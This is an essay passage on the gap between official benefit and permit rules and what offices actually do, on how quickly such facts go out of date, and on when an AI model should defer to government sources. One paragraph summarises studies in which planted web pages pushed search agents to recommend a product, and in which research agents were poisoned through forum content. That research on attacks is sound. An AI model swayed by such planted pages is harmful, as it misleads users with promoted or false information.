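The rates are also rougher than their two decimal places suggest, because they can be wrong in both directions. If an applicant for expedited service misses her interview, reviewers may record the case as late even though the office followed the rules. The measure also leaves out applications that the office properly put on hold because the household hadn't supplied proof, so someone who spends six weeks looking for an old payslip may not be counted.

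For a family in Georgia, "30 days" correctly states the law, but it would have been a wrong forecast for nearly four in ten of the applications counted there, although some of those had the shorter seven-day limit. The rate also doesn't show how late the decisions were, since a decision on day 31 and one on day 90 both count as a miss. Applicants may not be told much about the delay either. In North Carolina, the NCDHHS computer system sends a notice on the first working day after the deadline, telling the applicant that her case is still pending and that she should ask her caseworker why.

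### How eligible people lose a benefit

SNAP households have to renew their eligibility periodically. The state sends a notice that the current period is about to end, and the household must return a form, attend an interview and supply any proof the office asks for. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) requires the notice to warn that missing the interview may lead to delay or denial, and that the household is responsible for rescheduling. If the household doesn't finish these steps, its benefits stop when the period ends, even if nobody has found that it earned too much. A household can lose its benefits this way because the notice went to an old address.

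States largely stopped removing people from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, during the pandemic, then reviewed everyone's eligibility in 2023 and 2024. According to KFF's tracking of those reviews, about seven in ten of the people who lost coverage had a procedural termination, meaning they lost it for a reason such as an unreturned form rather than a finding that they were ineligible. Some of them had probably found other insurance or knew they no longer qualified, and so didn't reply. The figure is therefore not a count of eligible people who lost coverage, but it does show that the published income limit alone would have been a poor predictor of who kept it.

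SNAP's official measure of timely renewals misses these losses almost completely. The Food and Nutrition Service divides the renewals a state approved on time by all the renewals it approved, after removing delays that clients caused. Suppose 1,000 households are due to renew. The state approves 700, 665 of them on time, and the other 300 drop out, including 100 that were still eligible. The state's rate is 665 out of 700, or 95%. It would also be 95% if none of the 300 had been eligible, or if the state had approved all 1,000 households, 950 of them on time. USCIS's posted percentile similarly leaves out everyone who is still waiting.

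Reviewers check separately for wrongful denials and closures, and New Mexico's goal was an error rate of 1%. But if the office sent the right notices and the household missed its interview, closing the case should count as correct. An assistant that told this household "you qualify, because your income is under the limit" would have been right about its income, but wouldn't have helped it keep the benefit the way the interview date could have.

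### Planning decisions that are late and on time

In England, most new building needs planning permission from the local council. The law gives councils 13 weeks to decide on a major development and eight weeks on a smaller one, or 16 weeks if the project needs an environmental impact assessment. A council and an applicant can agree in writing to a later date, and a decision by that date counts as on time. The housing ministry's *Planning applications in England* (2026) gives results for January to March 2026 both with and without counting these agreed later dates.

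| Type of application | Legal limit | Decided within the limit | Counted as on time, with agreed extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 13 weeks | 19% | 91% |
| Minor | 8 weeks | 38% | 87% |
| Other | 8 weeks | 56% | 90% |

The 19% may be slightly too low. Some form of agreement covered 77% of major decisions, and councils decided 81% of the remaining 23% within 13 weeks. Since 81% of 23% is about 19%, the figure seems to count only applications without an agreement. If a council agreed to a longer timetable but decided in 12 weeks anyway, that decision wouldn't be counted.

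Benefit and permit rules probably differ from office practice in only a few cases. *An accelerated planning system* (2024), a consultation paper from the then Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, estimated that the median major application took about 28 weeks. An assistant could tell a developer that the limit is 13 weeks and that councils decide 91% of major applications on time. Both statements are official and accurate, but together they would suggest a wait less than half as long as the typical one.

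Extensions were once rare. *The Use and Impact of Extensions of Time (EoTs) in Planning Practice* (Dobson, 2025) reproduces ministry figures showing that some form of agreement accompanied 25,774 of the 409,845 applications councils decided in 2014–15 (6%), and 141,647 of the 332,965 they decided in 2023–24 (43%). Councils' net spending on planning fell by 43% between 2009–10 and 2020–21.

### What the targets reward

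If a council decides fewer than 60% of its major applications on time, or fewer than 70% of the others, the government can designate it as underperforming. Applicants can then apply to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body, instead. For both thresholds, a decision made within an extension counts as on time. Without extensions, almost every council would fail. According to the 2024 consultation paper, only 1% of councils decided 60% or more of their major applications within the legal limit, and only about 10% decided 70% or more of the others within it.

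A council that is about to miss a deadline therefore has a strong reason to ask for an extension, even if the extra time doesn't help the applicant. Dobson interviewed ten private planning consultants, who deal with councils on applicants' behalf. They largely accepted that planning officers often need longer, but they resented late requests. One described how the eight weeks run out without a word from the council. Two or three weeks later, the officer writes that the decision is ready but the council needs an extension until Friday to issue it. The consultant called this "ransoming my decision". Another said that clients always agree, for the sake of the relationship. A third reported emails in which the officer said they would treat three days' silence as consent.

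Agreeing to an extension can also cost the applicant a refund. Under the government's planning guarantee, a council must otherwise refund the fee if it takes too long to decide.

The legal period begins only when the council accepts an application as valid, and one consultant said that some councils took more than eight weeks to do that for a minor application. A homeowner could therefore wait 16 weeks for a decision, without any extension, and the statistics would still count the application as meeting the eight-week limit.

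Ten consultants are a small sample, and none spoke for a council. According to Dobson, councils made most of their requests professionally. But the ministry itself wrote in 2024 that extensions can mask poor performance. It proposed a second test requiring councils to decide 50% of major applications and 60% of the others within the legal limit. A general election that July interrupted the plan, and the thresholds in the ministry's June 2026 release still include extensions. The ministry does now publish both percentages, so readers who look beyond the first can see the gap.

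Ballotpedia reports that, from fiscal year 2028, a 2025 law will require states with a SNAP payment error rate above 6% to pay part of the cost of benefits, which the federal government has until now covered in full. The error rate counts benefits that go to ineligible households or in the wrong amount, but not eligible families who get nothing because they didn't send in a payslip. A state that wants to stay under 6% therefore has a reason to ask for more proof, even though each extra document is another that an eligible family can fail to send.

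It's too early to know whether states will react this way. The latest error rates mostly predate the law, as APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, points out in its statement *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026).

### The case for discretion

Councils deny that extensions to planning deadlines hide bad work. The Local Government Association's *LGA submission to DLUHC’s consultation on an accelerated planning system* argues that extensions instead hide outdated deadlines, which governments have not changed since the 1990s while giving planners many more things to consider. Both sides must agree to an extension, the association says, and the extra time often lets them hear from a specialist body or finish a legal agreement.

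The consultants accepted the principle. The one who complained of ransomed decisions said a council should write in week seven of eight to explain, for example, that the county's highways team has a three-week backlog, and ask for three more weeks. The consultant would be happy to agree to that, but said councils often let the deadline pass without contacting the applicant. Dobson adds that an extension can keep negotiations going when the applicant might otherwise face a refusal as the deadline approaches. The association warns that stricter time limits with refunds could lead to more such refusals, since a council could protect its fee by refusing an application that a couple of weeks' work would have fixed. The proportion of decisions made within the limit would then rise, but applicants would be worse off.

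This seems right but incomplete. The association's case depends on the applicant having a real choice, and she has little choice when the decision is already written. The statistics count a request in week seven the same as one in week eleven, so nobody can tell from the 91% how many extensions helped anyone.

Councils and builders agree that staff shortages are at least one cause of the delays. The Local Government Association reported that nearly 60% of councils had difficulty recruiting planners. The Home Builders Federation's *Planning staff shortages worsen despite Government reforms, further delaying housing delivery* (2026) found that 90% of planning departments in England and Wales were understaffed. If they are right, changing how the ministry counts late decisions won't do much to shorten the wait.

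Food assistance offices have good reasons for discretion as well. Under the federal regulation, states should choose procedures that suit their households, including people with special needs. A caseworker who phones a second time before closing a case may be going beyond the written procedure, and few applicants would object. But an assistant can't promise a second call, because another caseworker might not make it.

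### Why the manual is not enough

Applicants could work out more of this themselves if they could read the guidance that staff use. Louisiana and North Carolina put their SNAP manuals online, but many local procedures are harder to find. Vals AI concludes that the most authoritative information about how SNAP works at the state and local level isn't public in a form that AI systems can reliably use. It recommends that states publish more of this information.

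Publication would help less than one might hope. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues found that policy manuals for public benefits require college-level reading ability, and they note that caseworkers themselves can struggle to understand and interpret the eligibility rules. Some of the difference between the rule and the practice is therefore error rather than discretion or a response to targets, and two caseworkers in the same office may make different errors.

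Applicants especially need the official answer when an office doesn't follow the rules. If a caseworker in Louisiana wrongly applies the 130% limit to the mother who earns $40,000, an assistant that had learned only what the office does would tell her not to bother applying. She needs to know that the limit in the manual is 200% so that she can contest the decision. A family in Georgia that has heard nothing by day 45 may be relieved to learn that delays are common there, but it has grounds to complain because the law allows the office only 30 days.

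## How sure to be about facts that change with policy

Louisiana's food assistance limit of 200% of the poverty level comes from a manual chapter dated 2025. An assistant that quotes the limit in December 2026 assumes the state hasn't changed it since. That is probably true, but the assistant's confidence should depend on how often such rules change and how old its copy is.

### A simple model of ageing facts

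A volatile fact is one that is likely to change between the time someone records it and the time someone relies on it. The simplest model assumes that a rule is equally likely to change on any day, however long it has already lasted. If it changes on average once every 18 months, then after t months

chance that the rule still holds = exp(−t/18)

where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Physicists use the same formula for radioactive decay. Of many such rules, roughly one in 18 changes in the first month, one in 18 of the remainder changes in the second, and so on. About 95% still hold after one month, 61% after nine and 37% after 18. An assistant's copy is more likely wrong than right once it is about twelve and a half months old.

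The time t should include the months between the user's question and when she acts on the answer. Suppose the assistant's copy of the rule is nine months old and she plans to apply in six months. Then t is 15 months, and the chance that the rule will still hold when she applies is 43%. Looking the rule up today would cut t to six months and raise the chance to 72%, but no search can rule out a change before she applies.

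Facts also go out of date at different rates. A fee that changes once every five years has an 86% chance of being the same nine months later. USCIS generally updates its posted processing times every month, so a nine-month-old figure has almost certainly changed. But a change from 21½ months to 22 wouldn't affect anyone's plans, so it makes more sense to count only changes that would alter what the user should do.

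The average interval between changes is hard to estimate. If a rule has changed three times in 54 months, the obvious estimate is 18 months, but with so few changes the true average could plausibly be anything from six months to seven years. The chance that the rule lasts another nine months could therefore be anywhere between 23% and 90%. Posted processing times are better documented. *USCIS Immigration Processing Times* (Sharma, 2026) has more than 44,000 records from daily snapshots since March 2022, which anyone could use to count how often a given office's figure moved by more than a month. These records would help less with a hold or a policy memo, which may not show up in the posted times until much later.

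### Clusters and known dates

The model assumes changes arrive evenly, but many come in clusters after an election, a budget or a court ruling. People applying for US citizenship in 2026 faced one such cluster. *Citizenship Applications Stuck at USCIS Surge Past 727,000* (Morales, 2026) reports that the government halted cases for nationals of 19 countries, including Cuba, in December 2025. At the end of April 2026, USCIS began to resubmit applicants' stored fingerprints to an FBI system, which temporarily stopped decisions. Courts struck down two USCIS policy memos in June and blocked them again in August, according to Esterline's October update. Between those rulings, USCIS confirmed that it had lifted the last suspensions for Cubans and Venezuelans.

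The average rate of change is misleading when changes cluster. Suppose a rule changes on average once every 36 months in quiet periods and once every six months in turbulent ones. If a fifth of all months are turbulent, the long-run average is one change every 18 months. But a nine-month-old copy has a 78% chance of being right if all nine months were quiet, and only a 22% chance if they were all turbulent. The simple model's 61% is too low in the first case and too high in the second. An assistant that knows a new administration is rewriting immigration policy should use the 22% figure, even if its estimate of the long-run average is correct.

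Other changes have a date that anyone can look up. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, removed several groups of immigrants from public benefits. CWS (2025), a summary from a refugee aid organisation, lists refugees, asylees (people granted asylum) and people admitted temporarily on humanitarian grounds among those who lose SNAP and Medicaid. Green card holders can still qualify. The law's provisions start at very different times:

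| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Refugees and asylees without a green card lose SNAP | On signing, 4 July 2025 |
| The same people lose Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program | 1 October 2026 |
| Medicare ends for people already enrolled who no longer qualify | By early January 2027 |
| States with high SNAP error rates start to pay part of the cost of benefits | Fiscal year 2028 |

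The ageing model does badly with the second row. If an assistant's information dates from July 2025, the model gives the old Medicaid rule a 44% chance of still applying on 30 September 2026 and the same chance on 1 October. The right answers were close to 100% for the first date and close to zero for the second. When a law sets a date, an assistant should use that date, and use the model only to estimate the small chance that Congress or a court intervenes first.

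Even when the date of a rule change is known, offices may apply it later. The SNAP restriction became law in July 2025, but at the end of October *Refugees will be among the first to lose food stamps* (Rayasam, 2025) still described the loss as yet to come. By December, many recently resettled refugees in Idaho who had no green card were off the programme, according to East Idaho News' *Idaho refugees to lose access to food, health benefits*. A refugee family that asked in September 2025 whether it qualified for SNAP could have been given a correct "no" while it was still receiving benefits.

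Announcements can also change waiting times before any rule takes effect, because people hurry to apply under the old one. In October 2025, 169,159 people applied for citizenship, the most in four years, according to an NPR story carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). It quotes a Cornell Law School specialist who thinks announced rule changes may have prompted some of them to apply. Those who joined the rush faced a longer queue while USCIS was also slowing down, from 78,379 cases completed in September to 37,832 in January.

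### When a refugee's insurance depends on the green card

The Medicaid change made green card waiting times matter for refugees' health insurance. Refugees could previously have Medicaid while USCIS considered their green card applications. Since 1 October 2026 they generally can't, so each extra month of waiting may be a month without coverage. KFF made this connection in its October data note on green card delays. Meanwhile, the posted time for what appears to be the refugee category had more than tripled in a year.

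Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New Immigrant Eligibility Restrictions Coming to Federally Funded Health Coverage* (2025) put the number of lawfully present immigrants expected to lose coverage under the law at 1.4 million, across Medicaid and other programmes. Cuban and Haitian entrants keep their eligibility, as do migrants from Micronesia, Palau and the Marshall Islands. Lawfully residing children and pregnant immigrants also keep theirs in states that have chosen to cover them, according to KFF's *1.4 Million Lawfully Present Immigrants are Expected to Lose Health Coverage*.

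A short official notice can give the right date and still leave a refugee unsure whether she qualifies. Utah Medicaid's *Changes for Immigrants* lists green card holders who have been in the country for five years or more among those who will mostly qualify. A refugee who received her green card after two years might conclude that she must wait three more. The list doesn't specify whether the five years apply to former refugees, so an assistant would have to check before telling her that she would be uninsured until 2029.

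### DACA renewals: the same rule, a much longer wait

A rule can also stay the same while the practice behind it changes. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) gives some people who came to the US as children protection from deportation and permission to work. Recipients have to renew it every two years. In fiscal year 2025, the median renewal took half a month.

The wait then grew so fast that most published figures were soon out of date. Newswav's *DACA renewal delays leave Dreamers without status and fearing detention* put the median at about 70 days from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. By the end of April, USCIS reported finishing most requests within about 122 days, two weeks longer than it had listed earlier that month. In October, CBS News' *DACA renewal applications face record delays, costing some their jobs* (2026) gave a median of seven months. The government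 says it has enhanced its screening.

Esterline gives a much lower median, 3.7 months for fiscal year 2026 up to 30 August. The two figures may well be compatible, because the fiscal-year median includes the quick decisions of autumn 2025, while CBS may have used only recent decisions. If so, the lower figure is accurate for the year but a poor estimate of the wait for someone about to file.

USCIS advises people to file four to five months before their DACA expires. American Community Media's *Slow Walking DACA Renewals Hurts Dreamers and the Economy* adds that the agency may reject applications sent any earlier. That was sensible advice when a renewal took two weeks. With a median wait of seven months, someone who files on the first day allowed and waits that long will have no protection or right to work for two months. The article describes a man called Andres who filed as advised, paid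 the $555 fee, and was still waiting seven months later, after his work permit had run out.

An assistant that checked only whether the filing advice was still current would have found that it was and passed it on. To warn him, it also needed to compare the advice with the current waiting time. It could then have told him to file on the first permitted day and talk to his employer about a possible gap.

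### Forecasting when policy might change

An assistant can deal with an uncertain policy by making a separate forecast for each thing that might happen, then weighting each by its probability. Suppose an office now finishes 90% of cases within eight months. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that present policy continues, and a 20% chance of a pause, under which the office would finish only 10% of cases in that time. The chance of a decision within eight months is then

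0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

So 74% is the right single number, and for some purposes it is all the applicant needs. For example, she may be booking a $200 flight that she can take only if she has her decision by then, and insurance that refunds the fare may cost $50. She should buy the insurance if her chance of having to cancel is above 25%. It is 26%, so buying is slightly better.

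For most plans, though, she would do better to hear both scenarios: "If nothing changes, nine in ten people get a decision within eight months. If the government pauses these cases, only one in ten will. I'd put the chance of a pause at about one in five." This tells her what to look out for. If the government announces a pause in the second month, she knows that her chances have dropped to about 10%, and she can postpone the move. If she had heard only "74%", she might not realise that she needed to ask again.

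The branches matter even more to anyone with a stake in several cases, because a pause would affect all of them together. An employer with 50 sponsored workers will get about 45 decisions or about five, and is very unlikely to get a number near 37. An employer who hears "74%" might expect 37 decisions and arrange cover for only the other 13 workers.

She can also use them to interpret a long wait. Agencies sometimes pause cases without announcing it, as USCIS did with refugees and asylees. Of every 100 applicants in her position, 26 would have no decision after eight months: eight whose cases were slow under the present policy, and 18 whose cases were paused. So if she has heard nothing by then, the chance that there is a pause has risen from 20% to 69%. That would be a good reason to contact a lawyer or her representative in Congress, and she couldn't have worked it out from the 74% alone.

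The least reliable number in the calculation is the 80% chance of no pause. The 90% can come from the office's records, and the 10% from an earlier pause if there has been one, but nobody can look up the chance that a government will change its policy. The ageing model provides a rough check. If policy changes on average once every 18 months, there is a 36% chance of a change within eight months. If slightly more than half of changes were pauses, the chance of a pause would be 20%. It should be higher in a turbulent year. With a 40% chance of a pause, the combined forecast falls to 58%, and with a 5% chance it rises to 86%.

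Keeping the branches separate also helps when an applicant knows something about her own risk that the assistant doesn't, such as that her country is on a list the government is reviewing. She can then replace the one-in-five estimate with her own and leave the rest of the forecast alone.

Two branches are a simplification, because a pause that begins in month seven does far less damage than one that begins tomorrow, and policy can also change in the applicant's favour. But the extra detail is rarely worth the length. If the chance of a pause is only 1% or 2%, the assistant can leave out that branch too, unless a delay would be disastrous for the user.

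### Three sizes for one backlog

In October 2026, news reports gave at least three figures for the number of citizenship applications waiting at USCIS. Morales reported 727,371, Newsweek's *Green card holders' citizenship approvals collapse before midterms* (2026) gave 742,138, and IANS's *Indian green-card holders face slowing US citizenship approvals* (2026) gave 813,453. All three figures come from USCIS data and are correct.

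The first two figures differ because they are defined differently. Both are for 30 June 2026 and come from the quarterly table that USCIS released in late September. *USCIS citizenship backlog tops 742,000 as 5 offices lead* (Mullick, 2026) explains that the total of 742,138 includes applications from members of the military, who have their own category. Without those 14,767 cases, the total is 727,371.

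The third differs by date. USCIS also publishes a monthly report on a smaller set of forms, which had reached August by the time IANS wrote its story. It shows the backlog rising by about 34,000 or 35,000 a month:

| Pending citizenship applications | Date of the data | USCIS source |
|---|---|---|
| 727,371 | 30 June, without military cases | Quarterly table |
| 742,138 | 30 June, all cases | Quarterly table |
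| 744,412 | June | Monthly report |
| 778,489 | July | Monthly report |
| 813,453 | August | Monthly report |

The agency's two figures for June still differ by 2,274, which is too small a gap to matter to an applicant. USCIS may have extracted the data on different days, but neither IANS nor Mullick explains the difference.

An assistant that preferred the most recent article would have chosen the older number. Newsweek published its article on 23 October and described its figures as the latest data, but IANS had published the newer August total the day before.

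A fourth possible measure of the backlog is the number of applications pending for six months or more, which NPNA, a partnership of immigrant groups, treats as a key measure in *Naturalization Trends* (2025). In August that number was 513,462, so a report that the citizenship backlog had passed half a million could have been as accurate as one that put it above 800,000.

For someone about to apply, however, the choice between these figures matters much less than the rate at which USCIS decides cases. Esterline found that the agency completed 19,562 citizenship cases in August 2026, compared with an average of 85,154 a month from January to August 2025. USCIS would clear the August backlog in under ten months at the 2025 pace, but would need almost 42 months at the August 2026 pace. If the assistant had used 727,371 instead of 813,453 for the backlog, the longer estimate would have fallen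 only to 37 months.

One wait applies if the old pace returns and the other if the new pace continues, so neither is a forecast by itself. The official times are closer to the old-pace wait. USCIS gave a median of 9.5 months for April to June, and IANS reports an average of 12.7 months in August. But figures from finished cases would be slow to reflect such a sharp fall in output.

Offices vary so much that estimating a wait from an office's recent pace can give absurd results. Houston had 31,057 applications pending at the end of June and had decided 4,878 in the previous three months, so it would need about 19 months to clear them. San Jose had 20,899 pending, but Newsweek found that it had approved only 317 in the quarter, down from 9,041 a year earlier. At that pace, ignoring denials, clearing them would take more than 16 years. An assistant shouldn't tell a San Jose applicant to expect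 that. The office had nearly stopped approving people, so her wait depends almost entirely on when it starts again.

### Why a page's date isn't the date of its data

Nearly every page an assistant might retrieve has the same problem with dates. Esterline's update is current as of 30 October 2026, but its figures for consular visas end in February, those for all USCIS forms in June, those for the smaller set of forms in August, and its student records in October. An assistant that took 30 October as the date of everything on the page would treat visa figures that are eight months old as current.

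A single number can have several dates too. Diaz (2026), in *USCIS Reports on Cuban Adjustment Act Approvals for September*, reported on 20 November that USCIS had approved 652 green cards under the Act in September. USCIS took the figures from its systems in October. Posted processing times can depend on even older events. CAST (2026), an organisation that helps trafficking victims, noted that USCIS listed a processing time of 30.5 months for their visa on 17 June 2026. USCIS updates its processing times page about once a month, but the figure covers decisions from the previous six months, often on applications filed at least two years before the decision.

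These dates are easy to confuse. QuickFiling's *USCIS Releases I-485 Quarterly Report for FY 2025 Q4*, a news item that seems to be machine-written, describes the quarter as "ending March 2, 2026". The federal fiscal year ends in September, so the quarter had ended five months earlier. *USCIS Releases Q4 Data on Employment Authorization Applications*, from the same site, gives 2 March as the date USCIS released its data for that quarter. The software seems to have mistaken the release date for the end of the quarter. A reader who believed it would have been certain of a fact that, under the 18-month model, had a 76% chance of still holding.

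A recently published page can also contain outdated statements. Sharma published a version of the processing-time data in May 2026 with a description that says USCIS publishes its estimates as ranges. The agency had replaced the ranges with a single figure four years earlier, two months after the daily snapshots began. The statement was probably true when the collection started, and the records themselves may be up to date.

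Phrases like "next year" go out of date as a page ages. The Georgetown page on health coverage opens with a prediction that "This time next year" 1.4 million people will lose their insurance. The page dates from 1 October 2025, so the phrase meant October 2026. An assistant that retrieved the passage in December 2026 without its date could tell a refugee that she had another year of Medicaid, when her coverage might already have ended.

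To avoid this, an assistant needs today's date, the date of the data and a rough idea of how often such facts change. Software can supply today's date. The passage may not give the date of the data, and that date is even harder to recover for something the model learned in training, where there may be hundreds of pages written before a change and only one written after it. The Open Data Institute found that chatbots rarely admit to not knowing something, so they can't be relied on to point out that a fact may be out of date.

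When a page gives no date for its data, an assistant can assume the usual delay in deciding how confident to be. In 2026 the tables for all USCIS forms were six months behind at the end of June and four months behind at the end of October. An undated USCIS total is therefore probably several months old, even on a page updated this week.

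## When an assistant should defer to the official source

An assistant that knows a posted processing time is four months old still has to decide how much to rely on the figure. It could defer, adopting the figure because it comes from USCIS, or it could weigh the figure against whatever else it knows. There are serious arguments for both, and philosophers have long debated a general version of this choice.

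### The case for deferring

USCIS both decides green card applications and writes the instructions for them, so no outsider can know better than USCIS on questions such as which edition of a form it accepts. If it requires a particular edition of Form I-485, it will probably return an application on an older edition, even if many websites recommend that one.

It is also easier to hold someone responsible for official text than for an anonymous post, whose author doesn't have to answer for mistakes. Official text usually has a known author and often a date, and a senator, an auditor or a judge can ask the body that published it for an explanation. Senator McCaskill could question Reno's posted time because USCIS had published it under its own name.

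Some unofficial pages are deliberately false. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that search the web before they reply. They added invented pages promoting a product or service to the search results for 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The rate at which models recommended the planted product ranged from 0% to 31%. Anyone can publish such a page, but getting one onto a .gov address is much harder. A few pages may be enough to mislead a research agent, since *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that these agents often rely on the same few Reddit threads, Wikipedia entries or forum posts even when they run dozens of searches.

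Honest posts can mislead too, because people who write about their waits aren't a fair sample of applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply in the same month, and 900 of them get a decision within eight months. If 1% of those 900 post about their wait and 20% of the other 100 do, the forum will have nine reports of a normal wait and 20 of a long one. A reader would conclude that about 70% of applicants wait more than eight months, when the true share is 10%.

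### The case against deferring

An official figure can be accurate but not be what the user needs. For example, neither USCIS's 21½ months nor Congress's 180 days gives an applicant a forecast. An assistant therefore has to work out what a figure measures before deferring to it, so deference still requires some of the judgement it was meant to replace.

The official body may also have a stake in the answer it publishes, which can affect that answer even if nobody lies. USCIS set its threshold for inquiries later than its posted times so that staff would have fewer questions to answer, and English councils have a reason to ask for extensions because these keep their on-time rates up.

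In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court gave two hypothetical examples of officials misleading the public on purpose. Officials who disliked a new restriction on benefits could tell people that it didn't apply to them. An administration that wanted to pay out less than Congress intended could instruct its staff to give advice that cost people their benefits. Schuster and colleagues, who found that models rank government sources first, think trust in institutions is generally good, but they caution that institutions "can be captured and lobbied".

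### Two philosophical accounts of authority

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when an authority knows more than I do, her belief in a claim p gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", rather than joining them as one more reason. Zagzebski calls this preemption. The reason doesn't depend on what the claim is, so if the authority had believed something else, I would have had the same reason to believe that instead.

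A person who accepts an authority still has his earlier reasons, but he no longer counts them when deciding what to do. In Zagzebski's example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing his hurry or the price of a ticket.

Preemption applies only if the listener first judges, as conscientiously as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out herself. Deference thus starts from trust in one's own judgement. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) argues that it must start there, because we can check whether a belief fits the world only by using other mental states that are open to the same doubt.

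One argument for deferring comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) calls it the Track Record Argument. Suppose an official page is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, an assistant working alone is right on 70, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the page will be right on 27 of those. An assistant that always sides with the page scores 90, but one that goes with its own answer in half of the disagreements scores about 80, because it is replacing a more reliable source with a less reliable one.

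Deference can also protect people from their own bad judgement. Lackey grants that someone who knows she is poor at recognising sexism would do better to accept a reliable colleague's word than to weigh it against her own faulty impressions. An assistant might be in the same position if it is easily swayed by planted pages.

Lackey nevertheless rejects preemption. One of her objections concerns absurd claims. Zagzebski argues that if a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, the patient would stop regarding him as an authority. But the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills. In Lackey's view, that is weighing the doctor's word as evidence, which preemption is meant to rule out. Lackey also asks what a listener should do when two authorities disagree, since the listener can't weigh one's word against the other's under preemption.

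She replies to the Track Record Argument that it is better to follow the authority except when you know it is wrong. Raz's own version assumes that there is "no other relevant information available", but an assistant often has some. If it can tell that five of the page's ten errors come from outdated text, it can correct those five and score 95.

Overruling the official page raises the assistant's score only if the assistant is right in more than half of the cases where it does so. If it overrules the page on ten questions and the page was wrong on only three of them, its score falls from 90 to 86. A specific reason to doubt the page, such as a law that changed after the date on the page, would often meet that standard, but a vague suspicion of government websites wouldn't.

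Lackey instead proposes treating an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, to weigh with everything else. Jurors already do this when each side calls its own expert. An adviser must also be able to answer questions about her advice. Lackey describes an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but she can't explain it or respond if he challenges it.

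*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it leads to trouble. *To preempt or not to preempt* rejects any general policy, whether it is to always replace one's own reasons with the authority's or to always add the authority's reasons to one's own. The debate was still open in 2025, when *Making sense of epistemic authority* asked what we owe to people who know more than we do if preemption is false.

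### The green card question on each account

Even on Zagzebski's account, "USCIS says 21½ months" is a poor answer to "How long will my green card take?" To apply preemption, an assistant would need to know what USCIS believes about the applicant's wait, and as far as anyone can tell, USCIS has no belief about it. The posted 21½ months describes other people's finished cases, and the agency said in 2020 that it couldn't project new ones. The assistant can adopt USCIS's belief about the finished cases, but that belief isn't a forecast for the applicant.

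Suppose USCIS did offer its posted times as forecasts. In the invented office at month 10, an assistant that let the posted 5.6 months replace its other reasons would have to ignore the 9,000 cases ahead of the applicant, which mean a nine-month wait. USCIS also publishes the size of the backlog, so this is Lackey's problem of two disagreeing authorities, except that both figures come from one authority.

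The assistant can instead weigh both figures, though in this office it should give nearly all the weight to the backlog estimate. An assistant that has read only the number 21½ is also in the oncologist's position, because it can't tell the applicant which cases the figure covers.

The two accounts lead to the same answer about which form to file. USCIS is clear on this, and its instructions would outweigh almost any evidence against them.

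Lackey's account therefore seems the better guide for an assistant. It lets the assistant defer almost completely where the official source is nearly always right, without requiring that much deference everywhere.

### Which questions the official text settles

The two questions differ because USCIS's instructions help determine which form is correct, while its posted time doesn't affect how long people wait. If the agency changed the posted time from 21½ months to six, nobody would get a decision any sooner.

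| Question | What the official text provides | What else the assistant should check |
|---|---|---|
| Which form do I file? | The answer | Whether the page is current |
| Is my income low enough for SNAP? | The answer, once the state's own limit is included | Whether my household falls under a special rule |
| Will I have a decision within 30 days? | The legal deadline | How often the office meets it |
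| How long will my green card take? | A measurement of finished cases | The backlog, the current pace and likely policy changes |

Many questions mix the two types. A mother who asks "Will I get food assistance?" wants to know whether her income is under the limit and whether the benefit will arrive. The state's manual settles the first question, but the second also depends on her interview and paperwork. An assistant can defer to the manual on the first and estimate the second. Majithia and colleagues graded chatbots on the premise that government text is the only authority, which is reasonable for the first question but not for the second.

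The scoring guide in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of how AI search cites its sources, gives education ministries and accreditation agencies a 5 as sources on education. It gives official technical documentation, such as the specification of a programming language, only a 4 because such documentation "may lag behind practical usage patterns".

### When the official advice is wrong

Even on a question of law, a user can lose money by trusting an official document. Charles Richmond, a welder for the US Navy, retired in 1981 because of poor eyesight and received a disability pension. He then drove a school bus part-time. Under the law at the time, he would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay two years in a row. In 1982, Congress changed the test to a single year.

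In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist described the old two-year rule and gave him a form with the same rule on it. The form came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the pension, and had been correct in 1981. Richmond took the overtime, earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

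He argued that the government shouldn't be able to enforce a rule that its own staff had misdescribed to him. Lawyers call this estoppel, a bar on going back on one's word after someone has relied on it. An appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if a law provides for it, and the law denied Richmond payment for those six months. The majority reasoned that if an official's mistake could entitle him to the money, officials would in effect be able to spend public funds against the wishes of Congress.

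The US Supreme Court also defended the rule on practical grounds. If agencies had to pay when their advice was wrong, they would probably give less advice, and people who can't afford a lawyer would suffer most. The justices assumed that official advice is correct in most cases, which is a good reason to keep consulting it, even though the advice Richmond received was wrong.

The ruling covers only claims for public money that a statute forbids, and the court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in other cases. But it had reversed every lower-court finding of estoppel it had reviewed, including some in immigration cases, so a green card applicant who relied on a wrong official page would be unwise to count on estoppel. Congress can also provide a remedy, as it did in 1989 for people who failed to apply for certain Social Security benefits because the agency's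 staff had misinformed them. They could count as having applied when they received the wrong advice or when they became eligible, whichever was later.

OPM still applied the rule in 2000, when it decided an annual leave claim from an employee who had relied on mistaken advice.

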